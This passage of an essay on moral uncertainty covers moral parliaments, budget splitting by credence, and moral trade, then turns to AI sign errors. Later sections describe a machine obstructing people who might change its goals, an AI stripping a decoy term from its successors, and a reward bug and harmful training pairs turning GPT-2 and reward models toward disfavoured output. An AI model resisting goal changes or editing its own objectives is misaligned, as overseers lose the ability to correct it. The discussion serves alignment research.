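| Lentil curry | Wrong | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible |

Under My Favourite Theory, she would choose the pork pie. If she chose the option most likely to be permissible, she would have the linguine. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

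This is less obvious than they suggest. Kira would enjoy the curry least, so it is the worst meal for the 40 delegates who care only about human welfare. The 30 delegates for vertebrates also prefer the linguine to the curry. Both groups would need something in return for supporting the curry, such as votes on another motion. If neither group gets anything and the 20 delegates against pork support the curry, the pork pie wins with 40 votes to 30 for each of the other meals, although 60 delegates think it is wrong.

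Newberry and Ord also argue that a parliament can find compromises that a weighted sum never selects. Suppose two options score (1, 0) and (0, 1) on two theories, and a third scores (0.4, 0.4). No weighted sum favours the third option, but one might think it better than an option that is terrible on one of the theories. However, if the scores are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities and each theory has 50 delegates, delegates on both sides expect 0.5 from the lottery and would refuse a deal worth 0.4.

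### What the parliament leaves open

Newberry and Ord admit that a parliament can be inconsistent from one choice to the next. Suppose the donor gives equal credence to three theories. The first ranks nets above hens above forests, the second ranks hens above forests above nets, and the third ranks forests above nets above hens. If she considers the charities in pairs, two thirds of the delegates prefer nets to hens, two thirds hens to forests, and two thirds forests to nets. With only two options at a time, no compromise is available to break the cycle.

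The parliament also has the grouping problem that Jenny's two decisions raised for bargaining. Newberry and Ord recommend using common sense to decide how many decisions to put before the parliament at once. They also connect the resulting inconsistency to the parliament's resistance to fanaticism. Nick Beckstead has shown that any approach to uncertainty about facts must be reckless about tiny chances of huge value, be too timid about them, or rank options inconsistently across choices. Newberry and Ord expect avoiding fanaticism about moral theories to involve a similar trade-off.

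A commenter on *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* raises a problem with isolated decisions. Suppose an agent on her deathbed has only one choice left to make. The slightly more likely theory ranks option A a tiny bit above option B, and the other theory ranks A vastly below B. The parliament chooses A because the minority has nothing to trade. One suggestion in the thread is to have delegates bargain before they know which decisions will arise. Another is to give them fictitious motions to trade over, without telling them the motions will have no effect. Both ideas could help when theories attach different importance to different issues, but not when they are exact opposites on every issue.

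The voting rules also need a justification. Newberry and Ord point out that political theorists disagree about the best kind of parliament, so fully specifying a moral parliament might be as hard as working out the ideal system of government.

### A share of the money for each theory

Some philosophers replace the parliament with a market. Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, treats each theory as the owner of a share of the agent's resources equal to her credence in it. The owners can spend their shares as they like, or trade and make contracts with each other. In Lloyd's main example, an investment banker has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours charities fighting climate change. Neither side would gain from a deal, so she divides her donations 60:40. Lloyd contrasts this with approaches that treat theories as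 voters, citing a 2021 paper by Ecoffet and Lehman, among others.

The donor can use the same method when one theory wants a larger population and the other a smaller one. Suppose x starts at 0.5. Spending £1,000 on one charity would raise it to 1, and spending £1,000 on the other would lower it to 0. If every pound moves x by the same amount, giving £600 to the first charity and £400 to the second leaves x at 0.6.

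| Method, with credences of 60% and 40% | Outcome | Average scores on x and 1 − x |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's parliament, if the delegates make no deal | x = 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Real proportional chances | 60% chance that x = 1, otherwise x = 0 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| Divided budget | x = 0.6 | 0.6 and 0.4 |

Both candidates are indifferent between the divided budget and the lottery. The divided budget has the advantage that neither candidate ends up with nothing.

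Kaczmarek and colleagues argue that splitting a budget in proportion to credence is close to common sense. In their example, Jane can't decide between a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens, and they think she should fund both. They also say that Open Philanthropy, which gives away billions of dollars, appears to follow a similar policy when it divides its money among worldviews. A weighted sum rarely supports splitting the budget, as James's choice between poverty relief and animal welfare showed.

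The method also limits the influence of unlikely theories with enormous stakes. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) describes a donor who could save a child's life or pay to convert someone to a religion in which she has almost no credence. According to that religion, saving a soul is incomparably more important than saving a life. If she divides her budget by credence, the religion gets almost nothing, however large the stakes. For the same reason, someone with 10% credence in Peter Singer's view that rich people should give most of their money to the poor would give away around 10% or a little more. This is much less demanding than a weighted sum could be. However, a theory's share also doesn't increase when we learn that the cause it recommends is a thousand times more important than we thought.

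The feeling that splitting is right may be unreliable. Lloyd notes that many people divide their savings equally among whatever funds they are offered. They put four fifths of their money into bonds when offered four bond funds and one share fund, but only one fifth when offered one bond fund and four share funds. Lloyd regards this as a bias, but finds the case for splitting donations between moral theories more convincing on reflection.

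Lloyd also objects that bargaining from a random dictator gives less money to risk-averse theories. Suppose a health theory with 60% credence scores √h, where h is its share of the budget, and the climate theory scores 1 − h. By the health theory's scoring, a guaranteed 36% of the budget is as good as a 60% chance of all of it, and the bargain gives it only about half. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory should get less money for being risk-averse. But there is a reason if the curve reflects diminishing value, because half the budget already achieves 71% of the health theory's maximum score. The objection is stronger if the curve reflects only aversion to risk.

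### Options that are nearly best on every theory

If each theory spends its share on its own favourite, the agent never chooses an option that every theory considers nearly best but none considers the very best. In the case of the giraffes and canaries, blocking neither mineshaft was such an option. If the agent takes proportional splitting literally and divides her bricks between the shafts, the debris kills every animal. Kaczmarek and colleagues accept that dividing the bricks would be absurd.

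They answer that the shares are only a starting point, and the theories' representatives can agree to spend the money differently if every theory does better as a result. Lloyd gives an example with 100 units of money and three goods, X, Y and Z. The first theory scores X at 10 per unit, Y at 9 and Z at −10. The second swaps the scores for X and Z. With equal credence in each theory, one representative buys 50 units of X and the other buys 50 of Z, so both theories score 0. If they agree to spend everything on Y, both score 900.

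Opposed effects make the gain larger, but they aren't necessary for it. If X and Z were useless on the rival theory instead of harmful, separate spending would score 500 on each theory, still much less than 900.

Plant, Lloyd, and Kaczmarek and colleagues all allow such deals, but they differ on how to choose among them. Kaczmarek and colleagues use Nash's solution. Lloyd wants a method that also works for theories without von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, so each side ranks the efficient deals that are no worse than having no deal. The agent then picks the deal whose lowest ranking by any side is highest. This method ignores how much better one deal is than another.

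Representatives can also trade across time. In another of Lloyd's examples, the agent has 100 units of money to spend now and 100 later, and gives equal credence to two theories. The first decision matters much more under one theory, and the second matters much more under the other. If the representatives split the money equally each time, each theory scores 750. If each representative controls all the money for the decision that matters more under its theory, each theory scores 1,100. If the agent's credences change before the second decision, Lloyd would work out the deal again using the new credences, so that an old deal can't bind the agent to a theory she has largely abandoned.

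Some decisions are hard to divide between theories. Plant considers someone with 40% credence that eating factory-farmed meat is seriously wrong and 60% credence that it is permissible. Ordering a meal that is 40% salad and 60% meat would still be seriously wrong on the first theory. Plant suggests that this person could eat the salad now and follow the other theory in a later decision. Careers are also hard to divide, since someone who spends 60% of her working life in one field and 40% in another may succeed in neither. She can instead choose the career that is best on one theory and give more of her income to a cause that is valuable on the other.

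### Sixty units against forty

When a variable should rise according to one theory and fall according to another, dividing the budget between them can waste most of it. Suppose an agent has 100 units of money, with 60% credence in a theory on which a larger population is better and 40% in one on which a smaller population is better. Suppose also that each unit spent on one side cancels a unit spent on the other. If she divides the money in proportion to her credences, she spends 60 units on raising the population and 40 on lowering it, which has the same effect as spending only 20 units on raising it.

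This is similar to what happens to a sign-flipped candidate in a weighted sum, where credences of 60% and 40% leave a net weight of 20%. But in the sum the cancellation is only arithmetic, while here the agent spends 80 units on efforts that cancel out. At credences of 50.1% and 49.9%, she would spend her whole budget to get the effect of 0.2% of it.

Now suppose both theories also value malaria nets, at 0.3 per unit, compared with 1 for a unit spent on their own side.

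| Use of the 100 units | Score for a larger population | Score for a smaller population |
|---|---|---|
| Each theory spends its own share | 20 | −20 |
| 80 on nets, 20 on raising the population | 44 | 4 |
| All 100 on nets | 30 | 30 |

Moving the 80 wasted units to nets raises both theories' scores by 24 without changing the effect on population, and it would still raise both scores if nets were worth only 0.001 per unit on each theory. By contrast, spending everything on nets scores higher than no deal on the likelier theory only if nets are worth more than 0.2 per unit on that theory. At 0.3, both deals score higher than no deal, but the one that leaves 20 units for the likelier theory's own cause scores highest.

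Plant notes that the representative of a theory with £1,000 might refuse to compromise with an opponent who has only £1, preferring to have £1 of spending cancelled out than to give up the whole plan. But a compromise only requires each side to move £1 to a cause they both value, which leaves the larger side £999 for its own purpose. The gain is tiny because little money would have been wasted without the compromise.

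The same approach helps when there are other theories to consider. Earlier, the donor had 40% credence that a larger population would be better, 38% that a smaller one would be, and 22% in a theory on which only hens matter. If she divides £1,000 in proportion to these credences, £220 goes to hens, and £380 on each side of the population dispute cancels out. If both population theories give hens even a little weight, moving that £760 to hens is better according to both. Hens then get £980, and the remaining £20 goes towards raising the population. With equal stakes, maximising a weighted sum would send the whole £1,000 to hens.

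All this requires a third cause that both theories value. If the theories are exact opposites over everything the agent can do, no such cause exists, so no use of the 80 units is better by both theories' standards than letting them cancel out.

### Moral trade between people

Real people can make the same bargain. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes Rebecca, who plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and Christopher, who plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. They both support Oxfam, so they agree to give it their combined $2,000 instead. Ord calls an exchange like this moral trade because it is possible only when people's moral views differ. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, they could still redirect $1,000 each, leaving him $9,000 for gun control.

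The charities don't have to be equally effective. If one achieves twice as much per dollar, $500 for it cancels $1,000 for the other. Disagreement about their effectiveness makes a deal harder but doesn't always prevent one. If Rebecca and Christopher each think their own side's campaign is twice as effective as the other's, each expects the two original donations together to do as much good as $500 for their own side. Both would still prefer to give the $2,000 to Oxfam if they thought a dollar there did more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own campaign.

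A website called Repledge tried to arrange such deals before the 2012 US presidential election. Republican and Democratic donors would send matching amounts to charities they had chosen instead of to their parties, and only the surplus on the larger side would go to a party. The founder asked the Federal Election Commission for advice on the law, but its members split 3–3, and the site closed before making any trades.

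Ord thinks lack of trust is the main practical obstacle to moral trade. Rebecca has to believe that Christopher will send the money to Oxfam, which he can prove with a receipt. She also has to believe that he would otherwise have given it to the gun control charity, which is much harder to check. Trade can also reward bad behaviour. Someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat, hoping a vegetarian will pay him to stop.

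In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill consider moral trade on a much larger scale. Here too, the gains are large when one group's values take few resources to satisfy. For example, if most people care little about the welfare of digital minds but could improve it cheaply, a minority who care a lot could pay them to do so. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that very advanced AI could make such deals easier by finding good trades and making contracts enforceable.

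Threats could undo these gains. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that on many moral views bad outcomes count for more than good ones, so even a small share of resources spent on carrying out threats could destroy most of the value of the future. People with the correct values may also be less willing to make threats, and so lose resources to those who do. Majorities can also block trade by banning what a minority values most. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares this to drug laws, which, on the view that only pleasure is valuable, may prohibit some of the best things money can buy.

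### When both sides are in one mind

A single agent avoids most of these obstacles. She controls all the money, so a deal between her theories doesn't require trusting another party to keep a promise, and she knows how she would have spent each theory's share without the deal. She also uses the same beliefs about how well the charities work under both theories. She can rule out threats by stipulation, as Bostrom does when he says that delegates should not blackmail each other, although he admits he has no full definition of blackmail.

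Rebecca and Christopher have their own money and can refuse to trade, whereas a moral theory has no money of its own. Ord points out that moral uncertainty has no equivalent of the default outcome in a trade, which is what each side gets without a deal. The property rights approach has to supply one by assigning each theory a share of the budget. With 100 units and credences of 60% and 40%, the less likely population theory can get at least −20 if it controls 40 units. If it controls nothing and the other theory spends everything, it gets −100. Its bargaining power therefore depends on the premise that credence should entitle a theory to a share of the budget, which someone who accepts the weighted sum would reject.

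The agent also has a reason to find out which theory is correct, but her theories' representatives may not. Suppose the theories favour unrelated causes, and a course of study would settle for certain which theory is correct. If she splits 100 units of money 60:40 now, in line with her credences, the correct theory gets 52 units on average, because it has a 60% chance of getting 60 units and a 40% chance of getting 40. If she studies first, the correct theory gets all 100. But by her credences, the likelier theory would then have a 60% chance of getting 100 units and a 40% chance of getting nothing, which averages 60, the same as it gets without the course. The other theory's average also stays at 40. If the representatives use her credences and value every unit equally, neither would pay anything for the course.

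Plant raises a related worry about someone who expects a philosophy course to move her credences in two theories from 60:40 to 50:50. Representatives of the theory that would lose credence would oppose the course. This example is unstable, because someone who expects to end up at 50:50 should adjust her credences now, but the problem of valuing moral information remains. Plant suggests adding undecided representatives. Lloyd instead makes each representative certain of its own theory and lets some of its expectations differ from the agent's. A representative who is certain its theory is true should expect reliable research to support it, so both sides would be willing to pay for the course.

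## How should a candidate that may have the wrong sign be treated?

An agent may not know whether having more of something, such as people or noise, is good or bad. She may also give some credence to two theories, one of which counts as bad whatever the other counts as good. In both cases she can weigh the two possibilities, look for evidence and wait. A programmer may also flip the sign by mistake, so that a machine pursues the opposite of what its designers intended. The machine is not uncertain about its goal, so its designers have to prevent the error or limit the damage.

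### Variables people might want high or low

Armstrong's *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* leaves open what a machine should do about a variable that people might want either high or low. A machine that maximises expected utility can deal with such a variable, but its choice depends on whether returns diminish.

Let z be the change in the variable from its current level. The change is worth f(z) under one hypothesis and f(−z) under the other, where f is an increasing function. If f(z) = z and the hypotheses are equally likely, every change has an expected value of zero. The machine then makes no effort to change the variable or protect it, so it will accept a change of any size as a side effect of something else.

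If returns diminish in each direction, f is concave, and

½f(z) + ½f(−z) ≤ f(0)

because the average of a concave function at two points is never higher than its value halfway between them. The machine now leaves the variable alone unless it has some other reason to change it. For example, if f(z) = 1 − e^(−z), the values are:

| Change z | Value if people want it high | Value if people want it low | Average |
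|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | −0.105 | −0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.393 | −0.649 | −0.128 |
| 1 | 0.632 | −1.718 | −0.543 |
| 2 | 0.865 | −6.389 | −2.762 |

The penalty for a change of 1 is about 100 times the penalty for a change of 0.1, so the machine allows small side effects and avoids large ones. As one hypothesis becomes more likely, the best change to the variable increases gradually, from 0.20 at 60% credence to 1.10 at 90%.

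This caution keeps the variable at its current level only if the hypotheses are mirror images around that level. If the hypotheses are √x and √(1 − x), which mirror each other around 0.5, a machine that starts at x = 0.2 with even credences would move to 0.5. The caution also disappears if the second hypothesis is −f(z) instead of f(−z), because the average is then zero for every change, however sharply returns diminish.

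### Knowing which way the error goes

A machine can also be cautious because it knows that its mistakes are usually in one direction. In *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, Armstrong (2019) imagines a robot crossing a room full of unfamiliar objects. It loses 1 point for every turn it takes and 10 for crushing an object that people value. From a few labelled examples, it estimates that people value one object in six. It therefore expects to lose 1.67 points for each unknown object it crushes, and it chooses a route that takes 9 turns and crushes two objects.

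Armstrong's robot can also learn that people underestimate how many objects they value. Suppose they value one object in three, but first say one in twelve, then one in nine, then one in six. The robot can infer one in three from this pattern, which doubles the expected loss from crushing each object. It then takes a route that crushes only one object.

The robot is careful because crushing an object may be bad and is never good. If the robot's model were instead that people want to keep one object in six and want just as strongly to destroy another one in six, the expected harm from crushing an object would be zero. The robot would then take the shortest route and crush whatever was in the way.

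In the comments on Armstrong's post, Wei Dai raises a harder case, in which the designers assign a value of zero to some kind of computation that is in fact terrible, and tell the machine that this value is certain. Dai asks how the machine could ever work out that they were wrong. With linear values, it would at first behave just like a machine that thought the computation equally likely to be good or bad, but only the uncertain machine would have a reason to investigate.

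### When symmetric errors cancel

Armstrong's 2019 post *All I know is Goodhart* treats the unknown sign more generally. A machine is supposed to maximise a true utility function U but has only a proxy, V. The error is W = U − V. If every possible error is as likely as its negative, the errors average out to zero and the expected value of U is V. The machine then maximises V as if it were certain V was right.

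In Armstrong's example, U is the number of nails a factory makes and V is the number of straight pieces of metal. As a powerful machine takes over the world's metal production to maximise V, the number of real nails collapses. If the error had the opposite sign, the true utility function would be

V − W = 2V − U

or twice the number of metal pieces minus the number of nails. Maximising V would do very well by this standard, but nobody would take it seriously as an account of what a nail factory is for. The two signs are therefore not equally likely.

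Armstrong turns this into a condition on the error. Suppose we know that maximising V would leave U lower than some default policy would. Since U is V plus W, switching from the default to the V-maximising policy must lower W by more than it raises V. If an error W meets this condition, then −W can't, because the same switch raises −W. Ruling out the errors that fail the condition therefore removes at least half of the original probability. The remaining errors no longer average to zero, and the machine maximises V plus their average. The condition is stricter for more powerful machines, because they can raise V further.

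We can see how this works with an example that Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, uses for a related purpose. A world contains happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can fall below zero, and limited resources require that 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. The proxy is happiness alone. Suppose the machine starts with x and y both equal to 3 and thinks that beauty is equally likely to be good or bad:

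| | Beauty is good: x + y | Beauty is bad: x − y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (3, 3) | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Proxy maximised (4.25, 0) | 4.25 | 4.25 | **4.25** |
| Balanced (3.32, 3.32) | **6.64** | 0 | 3.32 |

The machine maximises happiness and eliminates beauty. But if it knows that maximising the proxy would make things worse than they were at the start, it can rule out the hypothesis that beauty is bad, because under that hypothesis maximising the proxy would raise the score from 0 to 4.25. It then chooses the balanced point.

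The result in this example also depends on the starting point. If x and y both start at 2, maximising the proxy raises x + y from 4 to 4.25, so it does no harm even if beauty is good. Neth uses this case against an earlier claim by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that, under a fairly general condition, maximising a proxy eventually does harm. They proved that maximising the proxy drives every feature missing from it to its lowest possible value. Neth replies that this need not make things worse overall if the lowest value isn't very low, and may even make them better if the missing feature is something bad. So we can predict from the theorem which way the neglected variables will move, but we need to know their signs to tell whether the movement is harmful.

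### Objections to the Goodhart argument

The main objection in the comments on *All I know is Goodhart* is that the machine learns about only one policy. Suppose two policies score 10 and 9.9 on the proxy, compared with 0 for the default, and the error on each is equally likely to be +15 or −15. If the machine learns that the first policy is worse than the default, it can infer that the error on that policy is −15. If the errors are independent, the second policy still has an expected value of 9.9, so the machine switches to it, with a 50% chance of doing about as much harm.

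The commenter suggests assuming that every policy with a very high proxy score is harmful, but worries that this may just be a complicated way of telling the machine to settle for a good enough score. Someone replying in the thread accepts that a single bit of information can't do much.

Another reader asks how a machine could know when to stop raising a proxy. In the example, the true utility is x + 2y, the proxy is x, and x and y together can't exceed 20. The machine starts with x = 2 and y = 10, for a true utility of 22. Raising x to 10 uses spare resources and brings the total to 30. Raising it to 20 leaves nothing for y, and the total falls to 20. The machine can't work out that it should stop at 10 just from knowing that maximising the proxy ends badly, because the right stopping point depends on how many resources are spare. With none, it shouldn't raise x at all, and with unlimited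 resources it should keep raising x forever.

It is also unclear where the probabilities come from. One commenter points out that we can't compare a proxy for someone's sense of beauty with the real thing. We can only ask the person how beautiful a limited number of things are, and the answers are imperfect measurements. The machine therefore needs some other basis for deciding which errors are likely.

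These objections show that Armstrong's argument can't produce a safe machine by itself, and he acknowledges that it can't find a good utility function by itself either. But the argument does show that treating an error and its negative as equally likely is a substantive assumption. If we make that assumption when we have reason to expect harm from the proxy, we ignore what we know.

### Theories that reverse each other

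Sometimes an agent has real credence in a theory and in its exact opposite. Suppose one theory scores the outcome x and the other scores it 1 − x, and x stays at 0.5 if she does nothing. Her possible treatments of the less likely theory lead to very different choices:

| Treatment of the less likely theory | x at 60:40 | x at 99:1 |
|---|---|---|
| Let it cancel against the likelier one | 1 | 1 |
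| Let it bargain from each theory's worst outcome | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| Let it veto changes from doing nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Exclude it | 1 | 1 |

Letting the two theories cancel leads to the same choice here as excluding the less likely one, but the results differ when the money could also go to a third cause. At 60:40, the more likely theory keeps a weight of 20% after cancellation and at least 60% after exclusion. If the dispute is about whether a larger population is better, excluding one side would exaggerate how much the agent knows. A rule that excludes any theory that is the negative of another also doesn't determine which one to drop, since each is the negative of the other.

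The right treatment seems different if the reversed theory is that animal suffering is good. Suppose the donor has 1% credence in this theory. In a weighted sum, it does little more than reduce the weight of the opposite theory by one percentage point. A veto would let it block every improvement in hens' lives. If she divides her budget by credence, £10 of her £1,000 goes to making hens suffer, unless both theories prefer a third use of the money.

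Lowering the credence to 0.0001% reduces that share to a tenth of a penny. But the share grows with the resources. With the same credence, an agent that controlled 100 billion stars would assign 100,000 of them to producing suffering. A rule that gives every theory a share therefore needs a way to handle reversed theories, whereas in a weighted sum they can usually be left to cancel.

### Evidence about a sign

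The most natural response to an implausible reversed theory is to ask how much credence it deserves. If the theory is about what a person wants, its sign should be among the easiest things to learn. A theory's exact opposite ranks any two options in the reverse order unless it ranks them equally, so almost any choice the person makes is evidence about the sign.

Suppose a person choosing between two options picks her preferred one 90% of the time. Each choice then favours one hypothesis about her preferences over its exact opposite by nine to one. Five independent choices that all point the same way favour one hypothesis by 9⁵ to one, or about 59,000 to one. Two hypotheses that differ only in the weight placed on fairness might make the same predictions about all five choices, and then the choices wouldn't distinguish them.

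Inferring what people want from their choices assumes that they tend to choose what they want. If a machine also allows for the possibility that they consistently choose the opposite, its observations fit both a person who wants something and pursues it and a person who hates it and pursues it by mistake. No number of choices can distinguish these explanations. The machine has to treat the first as much more likely from the start, which is reasonable but doesn't come from the choices.

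The evidence about moral theories consists of arguments and judgements about cases. Almost everyone judges that torturing someone for no reason is wrong, so a theory that reverses this deserves very little credence. We have no comparable evidence about whether a larger population would be better, and reasonable people disagree. A theory that reverses the value of a larger population therefore deserves more credence than one that reverses the judgement about torture, although the two reversals look the same mathematically.

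### Malicious preferences

Harsanyi, whose theorem supports adding up people's utilities, didn't think every preference should count. In his essay in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, edited by Sen and Williams (1982), he considers only people's "true" preferences, meaning what they would want if they had all the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and were in a good state of mind for choosing, rather than what their behaviour shows they want. This excludes preferences that rest on mistakes. He also excludes true preferences that stem from sadism, envy, resentment or malice.

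His reason is that, for a utilitarian, our duties to other people rest on goodwill and sympathy. Goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt someone else out of sheer malice. The malicious person remains a member of the moral community, but the hostile part of his personality doesn't help determine what counts as good for society.

Harsanyi mentions that another utilitarian, J. J. C. Smart, took the opposite view, and admits he has no general test for which preferences are legitimate. Sen and Williams give a case that is hard to classify. Mr A doesn't want to read a certain book, but he wants even more strongly that Ms B not read it. They suggest that A's wish about his own reading may matter more, although it is weaker. Harsanyi's exclusion wouldn't necessarily apply to A's wish about B, because A may think the book would harm her.

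Harsanyi's reason for excluding malicious preferences doesn't easily apply to hypotheses about what is valuable, because it concerns what we owe to the person who has the preference, and we owe nothing to a hypothesis. Excluding a hypothesis also means treating it as certainly false, so no evidence can make us reconsider it. Someone who excludes a malicious preference can still acknowledge that the preference exists and how strong it is.

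The claim that morality rests on goodwill, and so that a theory on which suffering is good isn't a moral theory, is a substantive claim about value. An agent who is nearly sure of it should have almost no credence in the reversed theory, so she has little need for a separate rule excluding it. If she isn't sure, defining the theory as non-moral doesn't remove her doubt about what she has most reason to do.

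The exclusion makes more sense when applied to part of a hypothesis rather than the whole. Suppose a machine is learning what Alice wants, and one possibility is that she values her own comfort and her neighbour's misery. Following Harsanyi, the machine could give this hypothesis whatever credence the evidence supports, but ignore the part about the neighbour when deciding what to do for her.

Excluding malice also leaves many exact opposites. If Alice wants the music in a shared room as loud as possible and Bob wants it as quiet as possible, their preferences about the volume may be exactly opposed although neither wishes the other harm. The two theories about population may also be exactly opposed, although each can rest on concern for the people it affects.

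### Waiting before an irreversible choice

When a decision can wait, finding out which sign is right may be worth much more than choosing well now. Suppose acting on the right theory is worth 1 and acting on its opposite is worth −1. An agent who is 60% confident in one theory and 40% confident in its opposite can expect 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 if she acts now. If she could wait for conclusive evidence, she would get 1, minus whatever the delay destroys. She should therefore wait even if the delay would destroy three quarters of the value, since 0.25 is still more than 0.2.

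Imperfect evidence can also be worth waiting for. If a test gives the right answer 80% of the time whichever theory is true, following it has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. But an agent who already has 85% credence in one theory would only lose time by waiting for the test, because even an unfavourable result would leave that theory more likely than not.

Waiting to learn which theory is true matters less when a compromise scores well on both. If splitting the donor's money evenly scores 0.8 on each of her theories, she can get 0.8 now, and learning the truth would add only 0.2. If the theories are exact opposites and she thinks them equally likely, the highest score she can guarantee on both is 0.5, so learning the truth would add 0.5.

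A decision-maker who can easily undo a choice doesn't need to wait. She can follow the more likely theory and reverse course if the evidence changes. The case for delay is strongest when one option permanently rules out the others, as letting a species die out does. But delay can itself affect the outcome. A population may keep growing while she thinks, and delaying indefinitely amounts to choosing whatever would happen anyway.

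Wei Dai objects to Armstrong that a machine that never resolves its uncertainty about human values will keep using resources on things people might want but don't, and that on a cosmic scale the waste could be enormous. Armstrong replies that this waste may be worth accepting to avoid maximising the wrong thing, especially if each additional unit of resources matters less to people than the last. He also thinks that some of the vagueness in human values would remain even if we knew everything about the universe and the human brain, in which case waiting would not remove it.

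Dai argues that the real protection comes from being able to shut the machine down. Without that, a machine with a fixed mixture of possible values might obstruct people trying to work out what they want, because they might later decide to change its goals. This is a strong objection to relying on the machine's uncertainty alone, since waiting is useful only if someone can collect the evidence and act on it before the irreversible step.

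### A flipped sign in a language model

OpenAI accidentally flipped a sign during early work on training language models with human feedback. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes training a version of GPT-2 to continue passages from books. For one task, people picked the most positive and happy of four continuations. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these choices, then trained the language model to score highly on it. They also penalized the language model for drifting too far from its original, natural-sounding text.

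While reorganising the code, someone introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually produce incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model kept writing natural language while training pushed it towards the lowest ratings. The instructions had told people to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if its tone was positive, so the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when it was continuing an innocent passage.

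The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after training finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests a remedy based on Toyota's Andon cord, which lets a worker stop the production line. With a similar mechanism, any of the people rating the text could have stopped the training.

The incident did little damage, but it shows how a sign error can turn a precise description of what to avoid into a precise target. A few samples of the output are enough to reveal such an error, just as a few samples are enough to learn a person's sign, but the danger is that nobody will check them in time.

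Training data can also reverse a reward, which is a different kind of failure from a bug in the code. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes reward models trained on 1,000 pairs of answers about medicine or finance. Models trained on pairs with harmful content preferred harmful answers on general questions too. A control group, trained on pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was preferred, did not. Ordinary language models trained on the same pairs showed the effect much less. As with the bug, a small change affected questions far outside its original subject.

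If a machine combines several candidates, the consequences depend on where the error occurs. If the error flips one candidate with 30% of the credence, the candidates with the other 70% still have the right sign. If the error flips the final total, the machine looks for the option with the lowest total instead of the highest. With log mixing, any option that scores zero on one candidate gets the lowest possible total, so the machine might choose one that is excellent on all the others. But it might equally choose one that is terrible on every candidate, so log mixing offers little protection.

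### Goals whose opposite is not catastrophic

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an entry on the website Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) proposes designing powerful AI so that a flipped sign would do less harm. He is concerned with outcomes worse than everyone dying quickly. If an AI contained a complete and correct description of human values, V, a single error could make it maximise −V. An extortionist could also use that description to work out exactly what to threaten.

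Yudkowsky first considers adding a decoy, D, to the AI's utility function, making it V + D. D treats some harmless event, such as the existence of paper with a particular meaningless code on it, as the worst thing that could happen. Suppose V ranges from −100 to 100, and filling the universe with this paper would lower D by 1,000. An AI that maximised −(V + D) would then gain far more from producing paper than from making people miserable, so the result would still be a catastrophe, but not the worst one.

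He explains that this wouldn't work because a capable AI would realise that the paper was a danger only because its own utility function mentioned it, so it would have a reason to remove D from any successor it built. The designers could instead choose an event that would probably happen at least once anyway, which would give the AI a lasting reason to keep D, but they would have to set the weights so that it put only a little effort into preventing the event. Even then, the decoy fails if the error flips V before D is added. The AI would then maximise −V + D, making human life as bad as possible while avoiding what D penalises.

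Yudkowsky prefers not to give an early AI a full description of human values. Instead, it would perform limited tasks and avoid large effects unless its operators had approved them. If people trained it with labelled examples, they would give the same label to death and to anything worse. Its goals then wouldn't distinguish torture from death, so flipping their sign would give it no reason to prefer torture.

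He accepts that we can't apply this strategy to every danger. An AI powerful enough to save the world is always close to one that could destroy it, just as a calculator that adds 17 and 17 to get 34 is close to one that gets −34. In such cases we can only try to prevent errors. But few goals would lead an AI to seek out fates worse than death, so he thinks designers can keep well away from those goals.

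The protection has a drawback when the AI works correctly. Suppose a good future is worth 100, death 0 and a future of torture −1,000. A gamble with equal chances of the good future and torture is worth −450, so a certain outcome worth 40 is better. If the AI scores torture the same as death, it values the gamble at 50 and takes it. A commenter on the Arbital page similarly objects that an AI forced to choose between causing extinction and causing something worse would be indifferent. It also wouldn't help a severely ill person who was begging to die.

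Another commenter doubts that a machine can learn what people value without also learning what they dislike. To find out whether someone values eating a cheeseburger, it has to compare eating one with not eating one, and to learn whether she values being free of pain, it has to know how she regards pain. Giving the worst outcomes a single label would hide some of these comparisons, but Yudkowsky admits that a simple error might still lead the AI to the full set of values. His proposal therefore conflicts with Armstrong's plan for a machine that infers everything a person prefers. The more such a machine learns about what people want, the more precisely it can identify the worst outcomes for them if its sign is flipped.
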